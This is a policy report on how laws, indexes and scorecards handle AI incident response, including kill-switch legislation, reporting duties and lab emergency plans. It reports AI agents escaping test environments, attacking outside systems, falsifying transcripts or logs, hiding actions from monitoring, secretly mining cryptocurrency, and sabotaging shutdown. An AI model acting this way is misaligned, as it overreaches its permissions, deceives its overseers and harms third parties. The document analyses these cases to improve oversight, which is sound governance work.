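Governments can also use laws written for other purposes to force a lab to withdraw a model, as the US did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No US law specifically required Anthropic to have the technical means to comply.

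### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill that has not become law, would create the missing duty. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack.

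Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says a company would need several abilities, including refusing new requests, cutting off users, blocking suspicious accounts, reducing a model's computing power and disabling individual functions. The company might also have to move services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This provision is the closest to a rollback requirement in these laws and proposals.

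The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities after a "covered incident". Such incidents would include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also qualify, a much lower threshold than the 50 casualties or $1 billion in the state laws. The order would have to be proportionate, so the Secretary might order limits on access before a shutdown. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the weights and records, and notify users where possible.

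Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face attack is evidence for his view, since it spread within hours and the secretary would have to consult two other senior officials before issuing an order.

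But the bill would also require companies to build and maintain their own controls, which could help them respond even if the government never issued an order. Thierer also worries that companies would do only the legal minimum. That could happen, but US law currently sets no minimum for shutdown, so his concern is a better reason to set the standard carefully than to have none.

A bigger weakness is that the bill might not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. According to Anadolu, the bill covers a company if it offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it, but the main model in the Hugging Face attack had no customers.

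### An invented case: a break-in with no injuries

A lab is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased agent in a supposedly sealed environment. The agent finds a route to the internet, breaks into a logistics company and copies its customer list. Nobody is hurt, and the repairs cost $2 million.

In California, the lab can quickly rule out three of the four categories, because there were no injuries and the damage is far below $1 billion. The fourth depends on whether the agent deceived the lab. The lab doesn't have to report the break-in if the agent only used a connection that someone had left open, but it may have to if the agent falsified its logs to hide what it was doing. The exception for tests wouldn't apply, because the lab was testing hacking, not trying to provoke deception. The lab would still have to decide whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.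 A skilled hacking agent that hides its actions is good evidence of one, but the lab makes the first judgement.

OpenAI's real incident raised the same problem. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the attack. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, calls that a mistake. Whether the law covered the attack may be less clear than the headline suggests, because investigators found that agents had falsified some transcripts.

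Illinois would apply the same test with a shorter deadline. New York probably would too, although its act originally had a broader definition of a reportable event. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says the original definition included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the behavior suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The hypothetical break-in would have had a good chance of qualifying under that definition.

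The EU's rules are the most likely to require a report. A lab that has signed the Code would have five days to report the breach if it counted as serious. The main doubt is whether the rules cover an unreleased model. The AI Act excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the Code's commitment on incidents applies to a model's entire lifecycle. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the agent ran on a model already on sale in Europe.

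The lab's reporting duty under state law would be much clearer if the break-in had disrupted warehouse machinery and injured a worker. The lab would then almost certainly have to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury.

The logistics company might have to warn its customers under ordinary data-breach laws, but only if it knew about the theft. None of the three state AI laws would require the lab to tell the company.

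In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require labs to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The invented case involves almost exactly this conduct. Monitoring would make the lab more likely to notice the break-in, but the law would also need to define incidents more broadly to ensure that the lab reported it.

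### Enforcement so far

Of the three state laws, only California's is in force. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including failing to report an incident or follow its own framework. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of the year's total. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill.

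New York will begin enforcing its act in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Only the state, not private parties, can sue under the act. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also required each large developer to register three contacts with the state, which would at least tell officials whom to call during an incident.

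The EU's penalties are much larger. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same $20 billion company, 3% would be $600 million. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained this power on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well California's reporting system works because the incident reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year, starting in January 2027. Ziosi (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. One choice is how much detail to include in the first summary. A count of incidents would show whether labs are reporting, but not how quickly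 they contained the harm.

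## How the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rates emergency response

Governments keep labs' incident reports confidential, but the Future of Life Institute publishes what companies tell it about their emergency planning. For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, it asked companies which of five emergency capabilities they had. The answers are only a small part of the evidence behind the overall grades. Z.ai claimed all five capabilities and received a D-, while Anthropic, which answered with links to its policies, received a C+, the highest grade in the index.

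### How the Institute arrives at a grade

The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. Until June 3, 2026, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies, mostly from public documents and press reports. They also sent each company a survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators, such as bug bounties and watermarking, in six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance & Accountability, and Information Sharing.

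Seven outside experts in computer science and AI governance then graded the companies, each covering the domains closest to their field. A reviewer gives a company one letter grade for a whole domain and decides how much each indicator within it matters. The Institute converts the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domain scores. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much weight a reviewer gave to emergency response.

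| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not included | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points, which appears to have lowered its grade from a C+ to a C, since the published scores suggest that a C+ starts at 2.3. The Institute's tables and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both give the grade as a C, although the Institute's text still gives it as a C+ in one place.

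The Institute publishes the index about twice a year. In late August its website still listed the July edition as the latest, and no newer one seems to have appeared since. Evidence collection for the current grades therefore ended more than five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### The question about emergencies

The Institute asked companies to tick every statement that applied to them:

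- The company can return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. It has successfully tested a full rollback, including of models in internal use, in the past 12 months.
- It can quickly tighten safeguards or restrict particular abilities, such as web browsing, worldwide. It has tested this in the past 12 months too, again including internal use.
- It has held at least one full live emergency drill in the past 12 months.
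- It has a written emergency plan for AI safety incidents, with a threshold for starting a response, a named incident commander and a duty roster that covers every hour.
- It has a 24-hour communication protocol and contacts at the relevant government agencies for particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats.

A company could also tick "None of the above", or choose "Other" and explain.

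| Company | Answer |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | Ticked all five |
| OpenAI | "Other", with a description of its own arrangements |
| Anthropic | "Other", with links to its policies |
| Google DeepMind | Returned the survey, with no published answer to this question |
| Meta | Returned the survey, with no published answer to this question |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | Did not return the survey |

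Only three of the nine companies answered the question, and only one used the checklist. The Institute allowed companies to skip questions, and neither Google DeepMind nor Meta ticked "None of the above", so their blank answers don't show that they lack these capabilities.

Each checkbox except the one about drills combines several claims. A lab that can roll back a model in six hours but last tested this 14 months ago couldn't honestly tick the rollback box. It would have to leave the box blank, just like a lab that has never kept an old version. OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback, the only rollback the company cited, was both too slow and too old to qualify for the box.

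The written-plan box has the same problem. A lab with a detailed plan and a full roster would have to leave it blank if it appointed an incident commander only when an emergency began. Separate boxes would let readers see which requirements a lab meets and which it doesn't.

The Institute didn't ask about some important parts of a response: who may order a shutdown, how soon a lab warns customers and victims, and what it requires before a restart. A company could satisfy all five items on the list and still take three months to warn a victim.

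The question is also a poor fit for open-weight models. The Institute notes elsewhere in the report that Z.ai has released the full weights of its frontier model without tamper-resistant safeguards. Z.ai's claim to a "global" rollback can therefore cover only its own service. DeepSeek and Mistral also release their frontier weights, so the same limit would apply if they answered.

### Changes since the 2025 editions

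The Institute has kept its survey largely the same across editions so that readers can follow companies over time, but the companies that respond keep changing. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, counts five respondents for the winter edition, the same number as in summer 2026. xAI responded in the winter but not in summer 2026, when Meta joined. The 2026 survey therefore provides no new information on whether xAI's emergency planning has improved, at a time when the company's grade has fallen from D to F.

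Z.ai's grade for Current Harms, the domain where the Future of Life Institute now presents answers about emergency response, rose from a D in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a C- in summer 2026. Over the same period, its grades fell from D+ to F in Risk Assessment, from D to F in Governance & Accountability, and from C- to D in Information Sharing.

Z.ai's five ticks may not explain the rise in Current Harms. The Institute added an indicator on incidents and responses to that domain in the summer edition, but it also added one on military use and tested newer models. Alibaba Cloud rose to a C- in the same domain without returning a survey.

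### Where the answers enter the grades

The Institute gave reviewers OpenAI's answer as evidence for the new indicator, Major Safety Incidents & Response. This indicator covers serious harm that a company's products caused, allegedly caused or could have caused, and how the company responded. The same evidence sheet lists Z.ai's five ticks under Alibaba Cloud's name.

Reviewers also received the full survey results, where the ticks are under Z.ai's name, and the Institute's summary correctly credits Z.ai. A reviewer who relied only on the evidence sheet could still have credited Alibaba Cloud with a drill it never claimed to have held. The two companies have the same grade in this domain, so readers can't tell from the published results whether any reviewer made this mistake.

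Current Harms is an odd place for these answers, because the Institute defines the domain as "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes", and a duty roster is a process. Its grading scale for reviewers covers how often a company's models fail, how well they resist attack and how well the company controls serious harm. A reviewer who followed this scale closely could give a B to a lab with no emergency plan if its models rarely failed.

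Most of the evidence under the new indicator concerns real cases, some of which show more about a company's response than a survey answer could. For example, the Institute describes a 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the suspect's ChatGPT conversations and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account eight months before the attack but did not notify the police, and it failed to detect a second account that the suspect opened.

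OpenAI first said the account had not met its threshold of a credible or imminent plan. It later apologised, made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible and promised Canadian officers a direct contact. OpenAI could truthfully have reported in a survey that it had an escalation threshold and staff who raised the alarm, but the dispute was over where it had set that threshold.

In January 2026 Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of people, including children. xAI first warned users that they would face consequences for making illegal content. Eleven days later it announced technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from editing images of real people in this way. Journalists then found that users could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. A lab that restricts a model in one product has to check every other product that offers the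 same ability.

DeepSeek's case shows that a company can contain a problem quickly and still communicate badly. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million records, including users' conversations. DeepSeek had no security contact, so the researchers messaged many addresses and guessed at employees' LinkedIn profiles. DeepSeek closed the database within about half an hour but never replied.

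The Institute also includes a control incident at Alibaba. During training, an agent probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside address and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall detected this before the researchers running the training did. Reviewers credited the company with having "properly addressed" the incident.

That is one of the few published comments on how a company responded. Most of the reviewers' remarks on Current Harms are about the harm itself, benchmark results or military work. The Institute's summary of their views on this domain doesn't mention rollback, drills or duty rosters.

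The collection of cases is also uneven, because it depends on what reporters, researchers and lawyers have made public. A company with hundreds of millions of users will attract more lawsuits and journalists than a small one, even if both respond to incidents equally well. The collection leaves out the July 2025 incident in which Grok praised Hitler, although xAI's response is unusually well documented.

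### Related evidence in other domains

Three indicators in other domains also bear on incident response, though none of them is mainly about it.

Risk Treatment is part of Safety Frameworks, a domain whose indicators the Institute borrowed from SaferAI. Risk Treatment covers how a lab controls access to its models, prevents misuse and accidents, and monitors its safeguards. Monitoring can start a response, but the Institute's definition doesn't mention a plan for what follows.

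The reviewers' comments on this domain are more useful for judging who could act in an emergency. Reviewers criticise Google DeepMind for "a lack of clear decision-making authority" on frontier safety and note that Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions.

Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions, in Existential Safety, covers how a lab detects and prevents misaligned behaviour in models it uses internally. One reviewer objects to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, because "detection is not prevention". That is a fair criticism of a lab that would only watch a dangerous model, but someone has to detect a problem before anyone can respond to it, and OpenAI failed to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

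The indicator on serious incident reporting falls under Information Sharing. In a related survey question, the Institute asked whether companies have a written policy to notify outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds their limit for acceptable risk. OpenAI answered that it has no such policy. Google DeepMind cited its framework, under which it aims to share relevant information with governments if such a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

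This answer seems to have prompted the Institute's recommendation that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses its risk thresholds. The Institute also advises Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority. These are the two recommendations closest to incident response. The Institute doesn't advise any of the nine companies to test a rollback, hold a drill or publish an emergency plan, although only one has claimed to have done all three.

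The Index advises Anthropic, by contrast, to take prevention as seriously as detection. This is reasonable, since some harm can't be undone. But a lab could follow all the Institute's main recommendations and still be unprepared when prevention fails.

### How much the answers could change a grade

Reviewers set their own weights, so nobody outside the panel can calculate the actual effect of an answer on the total score. The table below gives a rough estimate by giving each domain a sixth of the total and dividing that equally among the domain's indicators. The last column shows the difference in total score between an F and an A+ on the whole indicator.

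| Indicator | Indicators in its domain | Share of total score | Largest possible effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Major Safety Incidents & Response | 9 | 1/54 | 0.08 points |
| Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications | 10 | 1/60 | 0.07 points |
| Risk Treatment | 4 | 1/24 | 0.18 points |
| Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions | 4 | 1/24 | 0.18 points |

The figure for the indicator that contains the survey answers is 0.08 points, less than a third of the usual gap between neighbouring grades such as D and D+. The answers themselves probably have a smaller effect, because reviewers must also consider the company's record of incidents.

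Together, the four indicators could move a score by about 0.5 points, but emergency response is only part of each indicator. If it made up a fifth of the evidence under all four, it could add at most about 0.1 points.

An extra 0.08 points would not change Z.ai's letter grade, because its score would rise from 0.88 to at most 0.96, and a D appears to start at 1.0. If emergency response counted for 1/24 of the overall score instead, Z.ai would have to improve on that indicator by almost three full letter grades to reach a D.

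OpenAI is much closer to a grade boundary than Z.ai. It needs about 0.02 points to regain its C+, which it could gain by improving roughly one letter on the incidents indicator alone. The same evidence could therefore change OpenAI's letter grade without changing Z.ai's, even if reviewers weighted it equally for both.

Differences between reviewers can have a similar effect. If four people grade a domain and one gives OpenAI a B instead of a C, the domain average rises by 0.25 points and the overall score by about 0.04, enough for a C+. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C therefore doesn't show that its safety practices, let alone its emergency plans, got noticeably worse.

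A reviewer could also give emergency response far more weight than in these figures, or none at all. If one indicator made up half of every reviewer's grade for Current Harms, it could move the total by about 0.36 points. The Institute leaves weights open so that experts can use their judgement, but this means readers can't tell how much weight each indicator received.

### Why Z.ai received a D-

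Z.ai's low grade mostly reflects parts of the index other than emergency response. The company received an F in Risk Assessment, Existential Safety, and Governance & Accountability, three of the six domains. It has not published a safety framework, and the Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel. Reviewers describe its reliance on government guidance for the most serious risks as "complete passivity".

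A company can't earn a good grade in this index through emergency preparedness alone. Even an A+ in Current Harms, which covers benchmarks and privacy as well as incidents, would raise Z.ai's overall score by at most about 0.43 points, to about 1.3, a D+ at best.

This is a reasonable way to build a broad index. A company that never tests its models for dangerous abilities deserves a low safety grade even if it can switch them off within the hour. The grade is misleading only when used to answer a narrower question, such as which lab would respond best to a faulty update. Z.ai's D- and Anthropic's C+ are weak evidence of how well either company would respond. The survey answers in the appendix are more informative about emergency response than any of the grades.

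### How far to trust the companies' answers

The Institute says it can't independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a "significant limitation given the high stakes involved". It also acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company is doing little or just disclosing little.

This weakness affects Z.ai's unsupported ticks most, though none of them is implausible. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time jobs, and Z.ai reports at least ten technical staff in its safety team. That makes a round-the-clock roster plausible, but it isn't evidence that anyone answers calls at night.

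Z.ai takes some risk by making specific claims in public. If it had never held a drill, a former employee could reveal that its answer was false. That risk gives the boxes it ticked some value as evidence, more than a general assurance that it takes safety seriously would have. The risk is smaller at a company without a clear channel for employees to report concerns.

OpenAI described close coordination in its answer, but during a later incident its incident-response leaders were still unaware of the agents' message board, or of its importance, on July 5. The answer may have described OpenAI's structure accurately, but it would have led a reader to expect that structure to work better than it did.

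OpenAI also told the Institute that it monitored all standard internal uses of its coding agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a cybersecurity test, so this answer, too, could have been true without covering them. No comparable public incident has tested Z.ai's plan or its monitoring, so the contrast between the two companies' answers may reflect what the public knows more than how prepared they are.

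The survey gives companies little reason to offer better evidence. The Institute asks them not to include confidential information and publishes their answers in full. If reviewers can't verify either statement, a company that admits its last rollback took 20 hours may get a lower grade than one that says it can act "rapidly".

The Institute could get better evidence without inspecting companies' systems by asking for the date of the last full rollback, the model involved, the products covered and the hours it took. It could ask for the same details about restrictions and drills. Companies could still give false answers, but they would have to invent details that employees, customers or later incidents could contradict. Reviewers would also learn whether a claim covers the whole service or only one chat model, which they can't learn from a ticked box.

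## How SaferAI and Guidelight score response commitments

The Future of Life Institute asks companies what they could do in an emergency. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, instead scores the written commitments in their safety frameworks. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards published a narrower assessment, which graded five labs on their published plans for containing a model that works against its own developer. SaferAI and Guidelight rank the labs very differently.

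### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, score twelve companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from industries with long experience of managing serious risks, such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four groups, and each group makes up a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong.
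- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it accepts, and which measurements call for stronger safeguards.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and the checks that they still work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, and what the company tells outsiders.

A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject and 10% if it only mentions it. It gets 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% if only minor gaps remain. The top scores are 90% and 100%. Commitments worded as "we may" score lower than those worded as "we will".

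One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the results for consistency. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company that disputes a score can see which sentence lowered it.

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything a company had published. The paper covers only frameworks, because a framework is a standing commitment, while a report on one model describes what the company did once. This makes the comparison fairer to companies that publish little else, but it excludes much of the best evidence on incident response, including OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o rollback and Anthropic's postmortems.

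SaferAI scored only companies that had pledged at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework and had then done so. Z.ai made the pledge under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, but had not published a framework, so it has no score. Yet it claimed more emergency capabilities than any other company in the Future of Life Institute's survey.

Total scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Anthropic also has the highest grade from the Future of Life Institute. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with a framework that SaferAI helped write. The paper discloses this, and anyone can check the published reasoning, but SaferAI's involvement is a good reason to give little weight to G42's lead over the companies just below it.

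### Which criteria concern incidents

Only one of the 65 criteria is directly about incidents. It covers whether the company has defined "escalation procedures in case of incidents", meaning rules for whom to alert and what to do. It counts for a quarter of the decision-making score, which is a quarter of the risk governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so its weight is 1/64, or about 1.6%. Security for model weights and related systems counts for 4.4%, nearly three times as much. The escalation criterion's weight is close to the 1/54 that the incidents indicator would have in the Future of Life Institute's index if its reviewers weighted everything equally.

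Other criteria deal with parts of a response:

- The criterion on halting asks whether a company will pause development or deployment if its safeguards fall short. It also asks for a process for "de-deployment", or withdrawing a released model. It is worth 3.3% of the total.
- A criterion on monitoring safeguards, worth 2.0%, asks how the company would notice that they had stopped working well enough.
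- Two criteria on new risks, worth 1.3% together, ask whether the company looks for unforeseen dangers after release and what it does when it finds one.

Together with the incident procedures, these make up about 8% of the total. No criterion is devoted to restoring an earlier version, warning customers or deciding when a stopped model may return, so a company could write an excellent rollback procedure and raise its score very little.

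SaferAI's term "containment" can also mislead. It refers to security controls that keep people from stealing a model's weights and keep the model from copying itself elsewhere. Amazon scores 74% on containment, the highest of the twelve companies, for nearly three pages on matters such as encryption. That score isn't evidence that Amazon could shut down an agent that was already misbehaving.

### What the companies scored

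The table gives SaferAI's scores in per cent. The last row takes the best score that any company achieved on each criterion.

| Company | Incident procedures | Halting and withdrawal | Monitoring safeguards | New risks after release | Total score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 25 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 33 |
| G42 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Meta | 10 | 50 | 50 | 63 | 21 |
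| Google DeepMind | 0 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Amazon | 25 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 18 |
| xAI | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 75 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 16 |
| Magic | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Naver | 0 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| Cohere | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 8 |
| Best on each | 75 | 50 | 50 | 63 | 54 |

NVIDIA has the best score for incident procedures because it commits to regular safety drills that test its emergency plans. Anthropic scores 50% for promising to develop procedures for pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access to a model, without showing anyone the procedures. xAI describes its steps in more detail than most companies but makes them all optional.

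Companies have written much more about approving a model than about handling an incident. Ten of the twelve score at least 50% on rules for deciding whether to develop or deploy a model, but only four do on incident procedures, which carry the same weight. OpenAI's documents show the same imbalance, and these scores suggest it is common across the industry.

No company scores more than 50% on halting and withdrawal, and the four that reach 50% fall short in different ways. OpenAI commits to halting development at its critical threshold, but its framework doesn't address withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic mentions withdrawal as a last resort. Meta's commitment applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so it might not cover a model if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one. xAI is unusually explicit about switching a system off, but it says only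 that it "may" do so, temporarily, if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

Meta does best on new risks. It describes periodic workshops for thinking through threats and commits to designing new tests for any it discovers. However, its process for adding a new risk starts only once a model can carry out a whole threat scenario. By then, a model with only part of that ability may already have helped someone do harm.

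Combining the four columns using SaferAI's weights gives Meta 44%, Anthropic 43% and OpenAI 39%. NVIDIA, xAI and G42 score around 30%, and no other company scores above 18%. Meta comes first despite scoring 10% for incident procedures, because the other three columns together carry about four times as much weight as that one. Even a ranking based only on these criteria would therefore be a poor guide to which company would handle an incident best.

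Incident procedures hardly affect the total score either. If Google DeepMind matched NVIDIA's 75% for these procedures, its total would rise by about 1.2 percentage points. Other industries have already worked out how to handle incidents, but a company that wanted a better SaferAI score would probably improve something else first.

### How the wording has changed

The method is most useful when a company revises its framework, because SaferAI applies the same criteria to both versions. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain circumstances. In the August version, xAI wrote "we may notify", and its score for incident procedures fell.

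Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. The older version listed what the company would monitor after release, including incidents of misuse, further tests of its safeguards, and statistics on how its monitoring and escalation were working. The newer version refers only to "post-market monitoring". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder for outsiders to tell who would make a decision.

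Stelling and colleagues point out that such edits may not reflect any change in practice. A company might have improved its internal procedures while shortening the public text. Neither company clearly explained its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether practices changed. Anthropic, by contrast, published a long explanation when it dropped its unilateral pledge to pause, so people can at least argue with its reasons.

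The scores in the table are becoming outdated. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and OpenAI did not publish the summary of its incident-response plan until May 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the paper is best read as a record of what companies had promised by the end of 2025.

### What the 54% ceiling means

No company's total score exceeds 34%, but a company that copied the best available commitment on every criterion would score 54%. SaferAI calls this figure the "peer ceiling", and it is three times the median score of 18%.

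The same calculation gives 57% for the four response columns alone. The imaginary company would take its drills from NVIDIA and its search for new risks from Meta. It could take both its halting policy and its monitoring from Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta.

The ceiling counters the objection that better commitments are impractical, because another company has already made each of them. The argument is strongest for governance, the group that includes incident procedures, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. The paper suggests that companies could borrow governance practices from banking, nuclear power and aviation. A lab can draw up a duty roster, for example, without any new science. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39%, perhaps because some of the necessary methods don't exist yet.

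The ceiling doesn't show that one company could keep all these promises at once. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The paper acknowledges that companies further from the frontier may face less pressure to carry out what they write. One of the 16 criteria covers emergency drills, where NVIDIA scored best. NVIDIA mainly sells chips, so a drill may disrupt it less than it would a lab with hundreds of millions of users.

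Copying the best halting policy would also leave large gaps. That policy scores only 50%, so a lab that adopted it would promise to stop building a dangerous model but would make, at most, a vague promise to withdraw it.

### Guidelight's scores for containment plans

Guidelight looked for a plan that covers what a lab cuts off when a model starts acting against the lab and when the lab takes the model fully offline. OpenAI faced this situation in July 2026. The table shows Guidelight's scores next to SaferAI's for incident procedures.

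| Lab | Guidelight, containment plan (out of 5) | SaferAI, incident procedures |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 3 | 25% |
| Google | 2 | 0% |
| xAI | 1 | 50% |
| Anthropic | 0 | 50% |
| Meta | 0 | 10% |

Google rises from last place to second, while Anthropic falls from joint first to joint last. This is partly because the labs published a good deal between the two assessments. The questions also differ. Anthropic's promise to develop incident procedures counts as partial evidence in SaferAI's scheme, but it doesn't specify which of a runaway model's connections Anthropic would cut first. Guidelight's question is a better guide to how ready a lab is for a runaway model, because it is closer to the decision staff would have to make.

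Guidelight found no evidence of any plan at Meta, according to ZURB's *anthropic left opus 46 live after it produced banned content*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was surprised by how little the labs have said about handling a real escape.

Guidelight gives Anthropic 0 and OpenAI 3 for containment, but this difference doesn't show in their overall scores, which are both 2.50. If the overall score is a plain average, Anthropic must have earned three more points than OpenAI in total on the remaining items.

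Averaging makes sense if strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Good monitoring makes a lab less likely to need its containment plan, but it can't replace the plan once it detects a problem. Guidelight could deal with this by printing each lab's lowest score beside its average.

### Whether a pause counts as a plan

OpenAI received a 3 mostly because it had paused workloads after incidents involving its agents and described the steps it took. It had no formal public containment plan.

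It is reasonable to give credit for this because a pause delays research and costs money, which makes it harder to fake than a written commitment. It also shows that someone in the company had the authority to stop the work and was willing to use it. Once OpenAI has described its steps, outsiders can compare them with what it does next time.

But OpenAI partly improvised the steps it took in July. It restarted its tests too early and was slow to find every copy of the models involved. A containment plan is supposed to prevent such delays. If a lab gets the same credit for working out a response during an incident as for preparing one, readers can't tell from the score which labs are prepared.

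Giving credit for pauses also favours labs that have had a reason to pause. Suppose one lab has never had a serious incident and keeps a thorough plan confidential, while another lets its agents escape and then stops them. Guidelight would have nothing to credit at the first lab but could give the second several points.

Scorecards should count a lab's conduct as evidence of what it can do, but grade it separately from the lab's plans. OpenAI would then get a fairly good mark for stopping its work and a low one for planning. Anthropic would probably also gain on conduct, because it too had halted tests and training tasks. It described those pauses on August 31, which may have been too late for an assessment made the same month.

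Separate marks would also make it harder for labs to substitute one kind of disclosure for the other. ZURB attributes some of the labs' silence to legal caution, and a lawyer interviewed by TechCrunch warned about overly specific promises. Describing a past shutdown is legally safer, so Guidelight's approach gives labs a low-risk way to improve their scores. The public would benefit from more such accounts, but a lab could keep publishing them without saying what would make it take a model offline.

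### Testing the model instead of the company

The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tests whether models refuse requests, so its results depend on how the models behave rather than on what their developers have written.

Refusal tests measure prevention rather than incident response. A model could refuse every dangerous request in the test while its developer had nobody on call and no way to restore an earlier version, so a good refusal score can't make up for a zero from Guidelight. Another lab might have an excellent response team but a weaker model, and a detailed containment plan wouldn't make that model less likely to help a criminal.

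One clear advantage of behavioural tests is that they don't require the developer to disclose anything. ZURB describes an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, that produced banned content in ten out of ten attempts and stayed available to customers, although the newest version had a fix. Reading Anthropic's policy would not have revealed this. Rolling back to that model would also restore the flaw.

Repeated tests could measure part of a company's incident response. A tester could report a way around a model's safeguards, then try it every day on each version the company still sells. The results might show, for example, that the newest model began refusing after two days and an older one after two months. Scorecards have almost no numbers of this kind. The method would work for flaws that anyone can trigger by typing a request, but not for an agent that escapes from a lab's internal network.

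### Checking the text against practice

SaferAI and Guidelight both rely on public information, SaferAI exclusively. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this means a company with strong internal procedures may score badly because it says little about them, while a company with an impressive framework may score well without following it. Their example of the second problem is xAI, which had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public document on a model's tests and limits.

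OpenAI's framework includes nothing about withdrawing a released model, yet the company rolled back GPT-4o in about a day. A reader who had only SaferAI's scores would underestimate the company's ability to withdraw a model.

SaferAI also scores whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is. A lab could earn a high score for a detailed escalation procedure that names a person at every stage, even if the procedure took three days to reach anyone who could stop the model.

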